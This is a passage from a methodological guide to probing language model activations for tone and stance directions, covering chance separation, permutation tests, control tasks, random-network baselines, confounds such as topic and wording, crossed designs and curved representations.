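The projections within each group have a standard deviation of about 1, so the gap has about the same value when measured in standard deviations. For *d* = 768 and *n* = 10, it is 12.4, and the groups are far from overlapping.

The gap arises because the researcher compares each prompt with a mean that includes that prompt's own activation. A formal prompt's activation, divided by *n*, is one term in the "formal" mean, and the dot product of that term with the activation is about *d*/*n*, or 77 here. Held-out prompts contribute to neither mean, so their expected gap is zero.

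Larger groups help slowly. The table gives the apparent gap between random groups in standard deviations, with the apparent AUC in brackets.

| Prompts per group | 768 dimensions | 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.4 (1.00) | 28.6 (1.00) |
| 50 | 5.5 (1.00) | 12.8 (1.00) |
| 200 | 2.8 (0.97) | 6.4 (1.00) |
| 1,000 | 1.2 (0.81) | 2.9 (0.98) |

A real concept adds little to the apparent gap that this noise produces. Suppose formality shifts the activations by four standard deviations, enough for an almost perfect classifier. With ten prompts per group in 768 dimensions, the apparent gap is 13.0, compared with 12.4 for random groups. On held-out prompts, the gap is 1.2 and the AUC is 0.81 for formality, versus 0 and 0.5 for random groups.

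The computed direction is also inaccurate in this case. Its cosine similarity to the true direction is only 0.31, but would be 0.82 with 200 prompts per group. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes a similar problem in image classifiers, where the direction for a concept can change between runs depending on the random sample of comparison images.

Unequal variances shrink the chance gap. If the principal directions of the activations have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the same calculation holds with *d* replaced by an effective dimension:

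$$d_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The effective dimension equals *d* when all the variances are equal, and approaches 1 when one direction dominates. The earlier two-number example, with variances of 4 and 0.25, has an effective dimension of 1.12. If 768-dimensional activations had an effective dimension of 30, two random groups of ten would appear about 2.4 standard deviations apart instead of 12.4. That gap would still give an apparent AUC of 0.96, which would look like a strong result.

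### Testing on prompts the direction has not seen

The first remedy is to compute the direction from some prompts and measure the separation on others. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, did this for 148 concepts, such as "dog" and "car", in an image classifier. They trained each probe on 50 images with the concept and 50 without. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%.

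How the researcher divides the prompts matters as much as holding some back. Suppose the formal prompts come from ten templates, such as "I would be grateful if you could …", each completed in twenty ways, and the casual prompts come from ten others. A random division puts completions of every template in both the held-out set and the set used to find the direction. If the completions change the activation only a little, the experiment effectively has ten independent examples per group, not two hundred, and much of the chance gap will reappear in the held-out prompts. Keeping all prompts that share a template or topic on the same side of the division prevents this.

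Scores from small test sets are also noisy. With ten held-out prompts per group, the AUC of an uninformative direction has a standard deviation of 0.13 around 0.5, so a score of 0.75 is less than two standard deviations above chance. With a hundred per group, the standard deviation falls to 0.04.

A good score on properly separated prompts rules out a direction that only fits chance patterns in the training set. A direction that tracks a confound can still pass every test in this section, because the confound is present in the new prompts too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also trained probes without any examples of the target concept, using images that the first probe had mistaken for it, and these probes still reached 74%.

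### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures what chance produces with the actual activations, without assuming that they are independent or bell-shaped. The researcher shuffles the labels, repeats the whole analysis, including the computation of the direction, and records the result. If the shuffled data also give gaps of 12 standard deviations, then an observed gap of 12 is nothing special. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the *p*-value, the probability of a result at least this strong by chance, as

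$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\;T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}$$

where *T*_obs is the real score, *T*_b the score from shuffle *b*, and *B* the number of shuffles. The formula never gives a value below 1/(*B* + 1), so 20 shuffles can reach 0.048 and 100 can reach 0.0099.

The number of prompts limits how small the *p*-value can be, however many shuffles are run. Five formal and five casual prompts allow only 252 ways of assigning the labels. Swapping the labels of the two groups doesn't change the size of the gap, so at least two of the 252 match the real result, and the smallest two-sided *p*-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. If the prompts come as five pairs, each a formal and a casual version of one letter, the proper shuffle swaps labels only within pairs. That leaves 32 arrangements and a smallest *p*-value of 2/32, or about 0.06, so the study cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

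Restricting the shuffle can also control for a known confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict success or failure from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Success rates varied with position in the text, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.28 AUC in Llama and 0.26 in Qwen. A study of formality could shuffle labels within each topic, so that each topic keeps its share of formal prompts.

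### Random concepts and the wrong kind of significance test

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, studied directions in image classifiers that separate examples of a concept from random images. They called such a direction a concept activation vector and scored it by the share of images in a class, such as zebras, for which a small step along the direction raises the network's confidence in that class. A score of 0.5 means no consistent effect. Because a random set of images also yields a direction, they repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random images, and used a *t*-test to check whether the average score differed from 0.5.

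Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, tried this test on concepts that should not matter, such as colour for recognising aprons and texture for recognising great white sharks. The concept came out as significant in 100% of cases. When they shuffled the labels of the concept images instead, the false positive rate was 5% for colour and 13% for texture, and a correction for multiple tests brought both to zero. They attribute the difference to the *t*-test underestimating how much the scores of meaningless directions vary. Repetition makes this worse because all 500 runs use the same concept images, so a quirk of those images appears every time and looks like a reliable effect.

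The later *Explaining Explainability* (2024) compares the concept's scores with those of directions trained to separate one random set from another, so it no longer assumes that meaningless directions average exactly 0.5. But it still applies a *t*-test to repeated runs with one set of concept examples, so the runs remain dependent. For tone, the equivalent of a random concept is an arbitrary division of similar prompts. A formality direction should beat the whole range of results from such divisions, not just their average.

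### Control tasks

Held-out data can fail to expose memorisation when the same items appear in both the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. New sentences consist mostly of familiar words, so a probe can do well by memorising each word's usual tag. To measure how well a probe could memorise, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict these tags. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

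A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags but also 92.8% on the random ones, so its accuracy on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy on the real tags than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random tags, was lower (26.0 points against 31.4).

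With prompts, the recurring items are templates and topics. A researcher can give each template a random label, train a probe to predict those labels, and test it on new completions of the same templates. High accuracy would show that a probe can distinguish the templates, and that the formality probe's score may also depend on distinguishing them.

Selectivity is an imperfect measure of the probe, however. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the ideal solution to a control task is pure memorisation, which makes it unlike any task in natural language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the activations came from an untrained model. The control score therefore depends on both the probe's capacity to memorise and how well the activations preserve each word's identity.

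### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* runs a similar test on BERT, a 2018 language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. A probe on this untrained network still predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive.

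The paper then compared the trained BERT with 100 randomised copies, using 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The later layers were starting to score higher than the copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were statistically distinguishable from the copies.

Random networks do this well because they still give each word its own vector. Averaging over a review's tokens therefore gives a rough record of its vocabulary, and positive and negative reviews use different words. Formal and casual prompts also differ in vocabulary, and words like "hereby" and "gonna" would be enough to separate them. Comparing a trained model with a random one rules out separations that depend only on which words are present. If the trained model does no better, its activations may still contain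 the information, but the separation can't be attributed to training. The BERT result covers one small, old model and averaged activations, so it is a reason to run the test on current models but doesn't predict how they will do.

A less drastic version keeps the trained word vectors and randomises only the layers above them. In Pythia-160m, a small model, the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in the latitude and longitude of named places. Random layers reduced this to 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. This may be the more useful baseline for tone, because a trained vector for "hereby" probably already encodes the word's register, and we want to know what the layers add.

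The paper also suggests random rotations of the activations as a baseline that takes little compute. They are no use for a difference in means, because the direction rotates with the activations and every projection stays the same.

### Searching over layers

The salmon seemed to respond to emotions because the analysis tested many locations in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. Testing every layer of a 32-layer model without that correction creates a similar problem. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test on meaningless labels would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

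The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0016 for 32 layers. A comparison of five prompts with five others can't reach that threshold, because its smallest possible *p*-value is 0.008. Larger studies can reach it, but they need at least 639 shuffles. Pfau and colleagues tested only five evenly spaced layers, partly for this reason.

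A better method is to repeat the search for each shuffle. The researcher tries all 32 layers on each set of shuffled labels and keeps the best score, then compares the best score from the real labels with these. This accounts for the similarity between layers and needs no stricter threshold. It also works for a search over token positions or ways of computing the direction, as long as each shuffle repeats everything the researcher tried.

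### When is a cosine similarity surprising?

Chance also affects comparisons between directions. The cosine similarity between random directions in *d* dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, which is 0.036 for 768 dimensions. A cosine of 0.15 between a warmth direction and a formality direction is more than four of these standard deviations from zero.

This baseline assumes that random directions are equally likely to point anywhere. Differences in means are not, because activation spaces are often anisotropic, meaning that they vary much more along some directions than others. Two meaningless differences in means will both tend to lie along the high-variance directions, and so resemble each other or each other's opposites. For separate sets of prompts, the standard deviation of their cosine is

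$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}{\sum_i\lambda_i}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{eff}}}}$$

With an effective dimension of 30, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.18 in size, so chance could easily produce a cosine of 0.15. The usual baseline is too lenient because values like this pass as discoveries.

Shared prompts cause a larger error. If a researcher computes one direction as formal minus neutral and another as warm minus neutral, using the same neutral prompts for both, any chance feature of the neutral group shifts both directions the same way. When the three groups are the same size and differ only by noise, the expected cosine between the two directions is 0.5. To get a baseline that accounts for both the shared prompts and the uneven variances, the researcher can shuffle the labels repeatedly and recompute both directions each time, still using one neutral group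 for both.

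## Could the direction track something other than tone or stance?

Suppose a researcher takes formal prompts from business letters and casual ones from text messages. The direction that separates the two groups could pass every test of whether it arose by chance and still track how much a text is about business. Topic would then be a confound, a property that differs between the groups along with the concept under study. Collecting more prompts from the same sources would reduce sampling noise but would not remove the confound, because the formal prompts would still be mostly about business.

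### How topic gets into a tone direction

Suppose that formality adds a vector **t** to the activation, that being about business adds a vector **b**, and that everything else is unrelated noise around a constant **c**. If 80% of the formal prompts and 30% of the casual ones are about business, the average activations are

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_1=\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{t}+0.8\,\mathbf{b},\qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}_0=\mathbf{c}+0.3\,\mathbf{b},\qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0=\mathbf{t}+0.5\,\mathbf{b}$$

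The difference in means is the tone vector **t** plus half the topic vector **b**. Suppose **t** has length 1 and **b** has length 3, at right angles to **t**. The squared length of the difference is then 1² + 1.5² = 3.25, and topic accounts for 2.25 of that, or 69%. The cosine similarity between this "tone" direction and **t** is only 0.55.

Projections onto this direction are a misleading measure of formality because they depend more on a prompt's subject than on its tone. Making a casual prompt formal raises its projection by 0.55, while changing its subject to business raises it by 2.50. A casual message about an invoice therefore gets a higher formality score than a formal letter of condolence.

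Testing on held-out prompts with the same mix of topics does not reveal the problem. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the confounded direction has an AUC of 0.80 on such prompts and the true direction **t** has 0.76, so a researcher who chose by held-out AUC would pick the wrong one. Among prompts on a single topic, the confounded direction's AUC falls to 0.65, while **t**'s stays at 0.76.

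The same algebra covers any number of confounds. If a share *p*ₖ of the formal prompts and *q*ₖ of the casual ones have property *k*, and that property adds **b**ₖ to the activation, then

$$\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0=\mathbf{t}+\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,\mathbf{b}_k$$

A crossed design makes every *p*ₖ equal to *q*ₖ. If topic is the only confound, the design might have fifty prompts of each type: formal business, casual business, formal personal and casual personal. The topic terms then cancel, and the difference in means is **t** plus noise. With random sampling, they cancel only on average. If half of the available prompts are about business and a researcher draws twenty at random for each group, the groups' shares of business prompts typically differ by about 16 percentage points, enough for topic to make up 18% of the squared length.

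Fisher's linear discriminant, which corrects for within-group noise, lowers topic's share of the direction's squared length from 69% to 24% here because topic varies within both groups. If every formal prompt were about business and no casual one were, the correction could not lower topic's share at all.

### Length, key words, author and grammatical person

Public datasets often have such imbalances. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) examined a corpus of sarcastic and sincere forum posts in which the sarcastic posts averaged 41.6 words and the sincere ones 55.8. A direction that tracked only length would partly separate the two groups.

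Differences in vocabulary can separate two groups of prompts much better than differences in length. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined 400 prompts that researchers use to find out whether a model represents being tested. A classifier given only how often each of 725 words occurred separated the test prompts from the ordinary requests with an AUC of 0.993, compared with 0.595 for prompt length alone. The most useful words included "choice", which is common in multiple-choice questions, and "write", which is common in requests. Any direction that tracks prompt format would separate these groups, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model represents being tested.

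Training a classifier on word counts is an equally easy check on tone prompts, but a high score is harder to interpret because word choice is part of tone. The word "gonna" makes a sentence casual, while "invoice" may be more common in the formal group without making a sentence formal, so it helps to check which words the classifier relies on as well as its score.

A direction that seems to track an author's style may partly track topic, because authors often return to the same subjects. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) used a classifier that identified who wrote scientific abstracts by their style with 53.2% accuracy. On abstracts that kept the topics but not the authors' styles, it still scored 31.0%, far above chance. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) found that probes for language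 learners' proficiency did poorly on new collections of texts, and suggests that the probes had relied on cues such as language and topic.

Grammatical person can also confound comparisons between stance prompts. If the favourable prompts are sentences like "I support the new bus lanes" and the unfavourable ones are sentences like "Critics call the bus lanes a waste", the direction may encode whether the writer is giving their own view or reporting someone else's.

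### Accurate probes for the wrong property

A probe that relies on a confound can score well until the confound is removed. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained image probes without any examples of the target object, and these still reached 74% accuracy. To see what ordinary probes had learned, they compared each one's direction with that of its object-free counterpart. The average cosine similarity was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the directions for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room. Images that scored highly on the car probe suggested that it responded to roads, buildings and vegetation.

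They then kept the objects in the test images but replaced the backgrounds at random. Accuracy fell from 83% to 55% for logistic probes and from 80% to 54% for differences in means, where guessing gives 50%. The oddness of the composite images may explain part of the drop. But probes trained to match the outline of each object fell only from 63% to 59%, which made them more accurate than the other two. The probes that were most accurate on the original images had apparently relied most on the backgrounds.

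More training images improved the logistic probes but not the differences in means, as expected from the algebra. A few images of cars on beaches can lead a classifier to give roads less weight, but they barely change an average over hundreds of images of cars on roads. The equivalent test for a tone direction is to score prompts with unusual combinations of tone and topic, such as a casual message about a contract or a formal note about a children's party.

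### Telling novels apart by style

Literary style is hard to separate from subject matter because every novel has its own subject. In *What's in a prompt?*, Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025) cut novels into short excerpts and ran them through Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. They recorded the activation of each excerpt's last token at every layer and trained a linear classifier to tell George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. With longer excerpts and deeper layers, the classifier was right more than 90% of the time. A non-linear classifier choosing among several novels was right 75% of the time. Three other small models showed the same patterns.

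The result shows that the last token's activation contains information about which novel an excerpt came from. It is less clear whether that information is style, because sample excerpts from *Silas Marner* mention the hero's name, his loom and another character's name, which could also identify the novel. The rise in accuracy with depth doesn't settle whether the information is style either, because the last token's activation has to collect both names and habits of phrasing from earlier tokens.

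Sarfati and colleagues recognise that names and subjects could identify a novel, and give several reasons to think that style matters too. The best is that the non-linear classifier confused books by the same author more often than books by different authors. But an author's books can also share a subject, as *Emma*, *Pride and Prejudice* and *Sense and Sensibility* do: all three are about courtship among the English gentry. Subject would be a weaker explanation if the classifier confused Herman Melville's *Moby Dick*, about a whaling voyage, with his *Pierre*, about a family in New York State.

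Shuffling the words of excerpts from both novels in blocks of the same size hardly affected the classifier, whose accuracy stayed between 92% and 97%. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the signal probably lies more in vocabulary than in syntax. That fits a theory that style is largely a matter of favourite words, but shuffling also preserves names and subject words such as "loom", so the classifier may be tracking what the novels are about.

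The remaining experiment used three French novels and their English translations. Classifiers trained on the French texts worked about equally well on the English ones:

| Pair of authors | Accuracy in French | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|---|
| Flaubert and Hugo | 79% | 82% |
| Flaubert and Zola | 63% | 65% |
| Hugo and Zola | 65% | 63% |

The vector from one author's average activation to the other's had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 between the two languages, so it can't depend only on French spelling or vocabulary. A translator replaces the author's words and rhythms while keeping the characters, places and events. Some features of style, such as irony or long sentences, may also survive, but the similarity is probably better evidence that the vector tracks content than that it tracks style.

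A stricter test would remove the names and hold out whole books. One could train a classifier on *Emma* and Nathaniel Hawthorne's *The Scarlet Letter*, then test whether it can tell *Pride and Prejudice* from Hawthorne's *The House of the Seven Gables*.

Different translations of the same book allow the reverse experiment, with the content fixed and the style free to vary. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, trained RoBERTa, an older language model, to tell two English translations of the Bible apart. They controlled how much content the two training groups shared with an overlap score:

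$$\text{overlap}=1-\frac{I(C;S)}{H(S)}$$

*H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about which translation a text comes from, and *I*(*C*; *S*) is how much knowing the passage reduces that uncertainty. The score is 0 if the groups share no passages and 1 if they contain exactly the same passages.

A classifier trained with no shared passages scored 94.9% on new data of the same kind, but 55.3% when the two groups shared all their passages. One trained on fully shared passages scored between 86% and 89% at every level of overlap. So style alone was enough for good accuracy, but a researcher who looked only at matched test data would have preferred the classifier that had mostly learned content. (Liu and colleagues retrained the whole network, so their result is about what a classifier learns from confounded data, not about a direction in an unaltered model.)

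A high overlap score does not guarantee that a direction tracks only tone or stance. In the example with 80% and 30% business prompts, the formula gives topic a score of 0.81, which sounds close to balanced, but topic made up 69% of the squared length of the difference in means.

### The choice of labels decides what looks linear

A poor choice of labels can also hide a direction that exists, as it did at first in a network trained on games of Othello, in which players place black and white discs on a board and capture each other's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) tried to read the state of the board from the network's activations. Linear probes did badly and non-linear ones did well, which suggested that the network represented the board non-linearly.

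In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) raised the accuracy of linear probes from 62–75% to 99% by changing only the labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours". An accuracy of 62% is no better than guessing the most common state of each square at each move. With the new labels, probes reached 91% even in the earliest layer.

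A little algebra explains the gap. Let *m* be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc. Let *s* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. A disc's colour is then the product

$$\text{colour}=m\times s$$

with +1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the activation contains *m* times some direction **w**. A black disc has *m* = +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. If the turns are equally common, *m* averages zero over black discs and zero over white discs, so the difference in means between the two colours contains nothing of **w**. A non-linear probe can multiply *m* by *s* and recover the colour, and such probes reached 98.7%.

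Nanda and colleagues also pushed the activations along their "mine" and "yours" directions to make the network treat a disc as the other player's. Measured against the altered board, its predicted moves then averaged 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the push. This makes it unlikely that the new labels merely described something the network doesn't use.

Stance may well work the same way. Suppose a model's activations encode whether a message agrees with the previous speaker, and a researcher labels the messages "for" and "against" the bus lanes. If the previous speaker favours the lanes in half the conversations, agreement averages out within both groups, as ownership does in Othello. The probe then finds nothing, even though the model represents something closely related to stance.

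A crossed design that balances the previous speaker's view against the label removes a confound, but it also cancels any signal from agreement with that speaker, so the study can miss a direction that tracks agreement. If such a study finds no direction for being in favour, the researcher should relabel the same conversations as "agrees" or "disagrees" and test again before concluding that the model has no linear representation of stance.

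### Confounds in the data and overlap inside the model

Tone and topic can overlap inside the model even when the prompts are balanced. Suppose the formality vector **t** and the business vector **b** have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and **b** is again three times as long. A crossed design recovers **t** correctly, but changing a prompt's subject to business raises its projection onto **t** by 1.5, while making it formal raises it by only 1. Better prompts cannot remove this overlap, because it is in the model's own representations. A researcher can measure it by computing both vectors from crossed data, and can reduce its effect by using a read-out that ignores topic instead of projecting onto **t**.

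In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) looked for this kind of overlap in ten models. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. For example, the argument from "All canines are cats" and "All canines are dogs" to "Some dogs are cats" is valid, but its conclusion is implausible. They built 1,280 such arguments, half with true conclusions and half with false ones, and balanced logical forms across the two halves.

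The models' answers still depended on plausibility. When Qwen2.5-32B answered without step-by-step reasoning, it recognised every valid argument with a plausible conclusion, but only 61% of those with an implausible one. Bertolazzi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector for validity, and another for plausibility from a separate task in which the models judged single statements true or false. The cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.48 to 0.64 in their two main models. The validity vector's similarity to the vectors for two control concepts, one of them harmlessness, was only −0.17 to 0.13. Adding the plausibility vector to the activations could flip a model's judgement of validity, and adding the validity vector could flip its judgement of plausibility.

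They grouped the arguments by the model's own answers, not by whether the arguments were valid, so a model biased towards plausible conclusions puts more of them in the "valid" group. Going by Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy figures, about 69% of the arguments it labelled valid had plausible conclusions, compared with 35% of those it labelled invalid. By the algebra for topic, the validity vector would then include about a third of the plausibility vector, even though the original dataset was balanced.

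In at least one of their tests, most of the similarity between validity and plausibility seems to come from the model rather than from an imbalance in the groups. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-14B made few mistakes, and its accuracy figures imply that plausible conclusions made up about half of each group. The cosine similarity still fell in the same range.

The same comparison would help with tone. Directions for warmth and informality computed from everyday messages may be similar only because warm messages are usually informal. If the directions remain similar when computed from a set where warm and cold messages are equally often formal, the overlap comes from the model rather than the choice of messages.

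### Matched pairs, crossed designs and regression

Researchers have three main ways to deal with confounds, and each leaves something uncontrolled.

| Method | How it works | What it leaves uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Write every prompt in both tones and subtract one activation from the other | Everything else that the rewriting changes |
| Crossed design | Include every combination of tone, topic and other chosen properties equally often | Properties that nobody thought to cross |
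| Regression on all labels | Estimate a separate vector for every labelled property at once | Unlabelled properties, crude labels and effects that do not add up |

Matched pairs hold the topic and the intended message fixed. But a formal version of a request is usually longer than a casual one, and a language model asked to write the casual versions may add exclamation marks to all of them. Researchers can match the lengths too, but this may remove part of formality itself, because courtesies take up words.

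Some experiments keep the key words the same and change the text around them. *Emo-H2A* (2026) used 200 sets in which the same positive quotation follows a description of either good circumstances, which makes it sincere, or bad ones, which makes it sarcastic. It compared the model's activations at the same word in both versions. Because the quotation is identical, any difference must come from the text before it, but that could still include the particular words used to describe the circumstances.

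Even when prompts are otherwise perfectly matched, a direction could track the specific wording used to create a tone rather than the tone itself. Noël took identical task texts and added wording that presented each one either as a test or as ordinary use. Each framing had six versions, which gives 36 pairs. For a given pair, the directions computed from two separate halves of the tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, but directions from different pairs had an average similarity of only 0.37. In one model family, the choice of wording determined whether larger models seemed to represent being tested more or less strongly than smaller ones. Similarly, a researcher who made prompts formal by always starting with "I would be grateful if" could get an equally stable direction that was specific to that phrase. Researchers can address this problem by expressing each tone in many different ways.

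In a crossed design, prompts can differ in content as long as the differences are balanced. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) crossed 221 event descriptions with eight tones or audiences and two sentiments. Crossing can change a result considerably. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe on activations from Llama 3.1 8B to tell benchmark questions from ordinary chat requests. She matched the lengths of the prompts, which had initially differed by a factor of two, and the probe was almost perfect on the matched prompts. But when she had the chat requests rewritten in benchmark format, it labelled 94.5% of them as benchmark questions. Rewriting them in an academic tone without changing the format had almost no effect.

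She then trained a probe on all four combinations of purpose and format, and the error rate on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. At first, some rewrites had included answers, a confound that partly hid the effect of format. With those answers left in, the original probe labelled only 55–70% of the rewrites as tests.

The crossed probe may still be detecting the source of a prompt rather than its purpose. Both sets of ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chats, while the test prompts came from other datasets. The source therefore predicted the label perfectly, and the probe could have learned to recognise ShareGPT's users. Devbunova describes some of the sets as proxies and doesn't claim to have shown whether the model represents being tested. Ruling out the source would require prompts with both labels from each collection.

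The number of combinations also grows quickly as properties are added. Five properties with two values each make 32 combinations, and some of those, such as a casual legal contract, almost never occur outside the experiment.

Regression can make use of less tidy data. With *F* equal to 1 for formal prompts and 0 for casual ones, *B* equal to 1 for business prompts and 0 for others, and *L* for length, one fits

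$$\mathbf{a}=\mathbf{c}+F\,\mathbf{t}+B\,\mathbf{b}+L\,\boldsymbol{\ell}+\text{noise}$$

to all the activations at once. The estimate of **t** then describes the effect of formality among prompts with the same topic and length. If 80% of formal prompts and 30% of casual ones are about business, getting the same precision as a crossed design takes about a third more prompts. With 95% and 5% it takes more than five times as many. With 100% and 0%, no number of prompts can separate the two effects.

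Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, used this kind of regression to test whether BERT's activations contain information about grammar as well as about individual words. A probe that predicts parts of speech can't settle this, because its predictions may depend only on which words are present. The researchers predicted the activations from word labels and grammatical labels together, then from the word labels alone. The predictions were worse without the grammatical labels, so those labels added information that the word labels didn't provide.

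Their method also measures how much of the variation in activations a property explains, which a probe's accuracy does not. In a speech model trained to identify speakers, a probe could recover speech sounds from the top layers even though the sounds explained almost none of the variation there. A tone direction could likewise separate prompts well while explaining very little of the variation in their activations.

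The answer depends on how good the labels are. Shen and colleagues represented each word by a fixed vector that ignores context. If BERT distinguishes two senses of a word that also differ in grammar, the regression may attribute the difference to grammar. Topic labels have the same weakness. If "business" covers both contracts and office parties, and most of the formal business prompts are about contracts, the regression counts part of the difference between contracts and parties as formality.

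## Is it one direction, and does it stay the same across contexts?

Suppose a researcher balances topic, length and wording, and formal and casual prompts still separate on held-out data. The researcher has found a direction for formality in those prompts. Researchers usually also assume that formality varies along a straight line in activation space, and that the line found in business letters is the same one they would find in jokes, contracts and chat.

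### Two groups always give one direction

Comparing two groups of prompts with a difference in means or a logistic probe gives a single vector, whatever the shape of the representation.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the two methods on 400 prompts, half calling for reasoning and half for factual recall. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, projecting onto the difference in means gave an AUC of 1.00, and so did a probe with access to all 1,024 activation values. Nabi reads the tie as evidence that the model does not spread the distinction over several directions. But both methods score prompts along a single direction, so they could tie even if the model did use several.

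Removing a direction and searching for another does not establish whether a label has only one direction. Once a researcher removes the difference in means from every activation, the two groups have the same average, and a logistic probe fitted to those prompts can do no better than a constant guess. Every yes-or-no label therefore appears one-dimensional. Removing the probe's direction instead can make a one-dimensional label appear to have more dimensions. In the earlier two-number example, formality moves the activation along only one vector, but the best classifier relies almost wholly on the second number. Removing that classifier's direction still leaves a difference between the groups along the first number, with an AUC of 0.63.

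To learn anything about the shape, a researcher needs prompts that cover more than two levels of the concept, or more than one context.

### Lines, planes and curves

A concept is one-dimensional if all its values lie along a line. If locating a value takes two or more numbers, the concept needs a subspace, such as a plane. The values may also lie along a curve or curved surface, which researchers call a manifold.

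A plane might hold two unrelated concepts, so Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, count a feature as multi-dimensional only if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. By this definition, latitude and longitude could be two separate features. A circle counts as a single two-dimensional feature because each coordinate constrains the other. On a circle of radius 1, if the first coordinate is 0.6, the second must be 0.8 or −0.8.

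"Not All Language Model Features Are Linear" reports features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B that need more than one dimension, including circles with the days of the week and the months of the year in calendar order. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. To test whether it used the circle, the researchers moved the weekday's position on the circle to that of another day and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. GPT-2 also has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of 49 correctly, so finding a shape in a model's activations is not evidence that the model can use it for a given task.

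These circles lie in a plane, and two linear read-outs together can locate any day. Engels and colleagues accept that the feature is linear in this broad sense, but not that it is one-dimensional.

Curved representations may be common. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarises a theoretical result by Modell and colleagues that if the mapping from a concept to its representation is continuous and one-to-one, the representation has the same topology as the concept. The days of the week would form a loop because they repeat, while a scale from casual to formal would form an unbroken curve with two ends, not necessarily a straight one. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that we should expect curved representations for concepts that vary smoothly, such as temperature.

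Researchers usually draw such a curve through a few group averages, and the points between those averages may not represent anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similarly small shifts.

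Gupta and colleagues also used prompts that ended just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Pushing the activation along the circle, halfway to the next day, changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Pushing it equally far off the circle, along the difference between "late" and "early", changed the predicted hour by one to two hours. When a prompt was undecided between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle rather than along it. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to form a circle.

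Gupta and colleagues point out that weekdays are discrete. A graded concept such as formality may therefore behave differently. The equivalent check for formality is to include prompts of intermediate formality and see where their activations fall.

### What a difference in means reports about a curve or a plane

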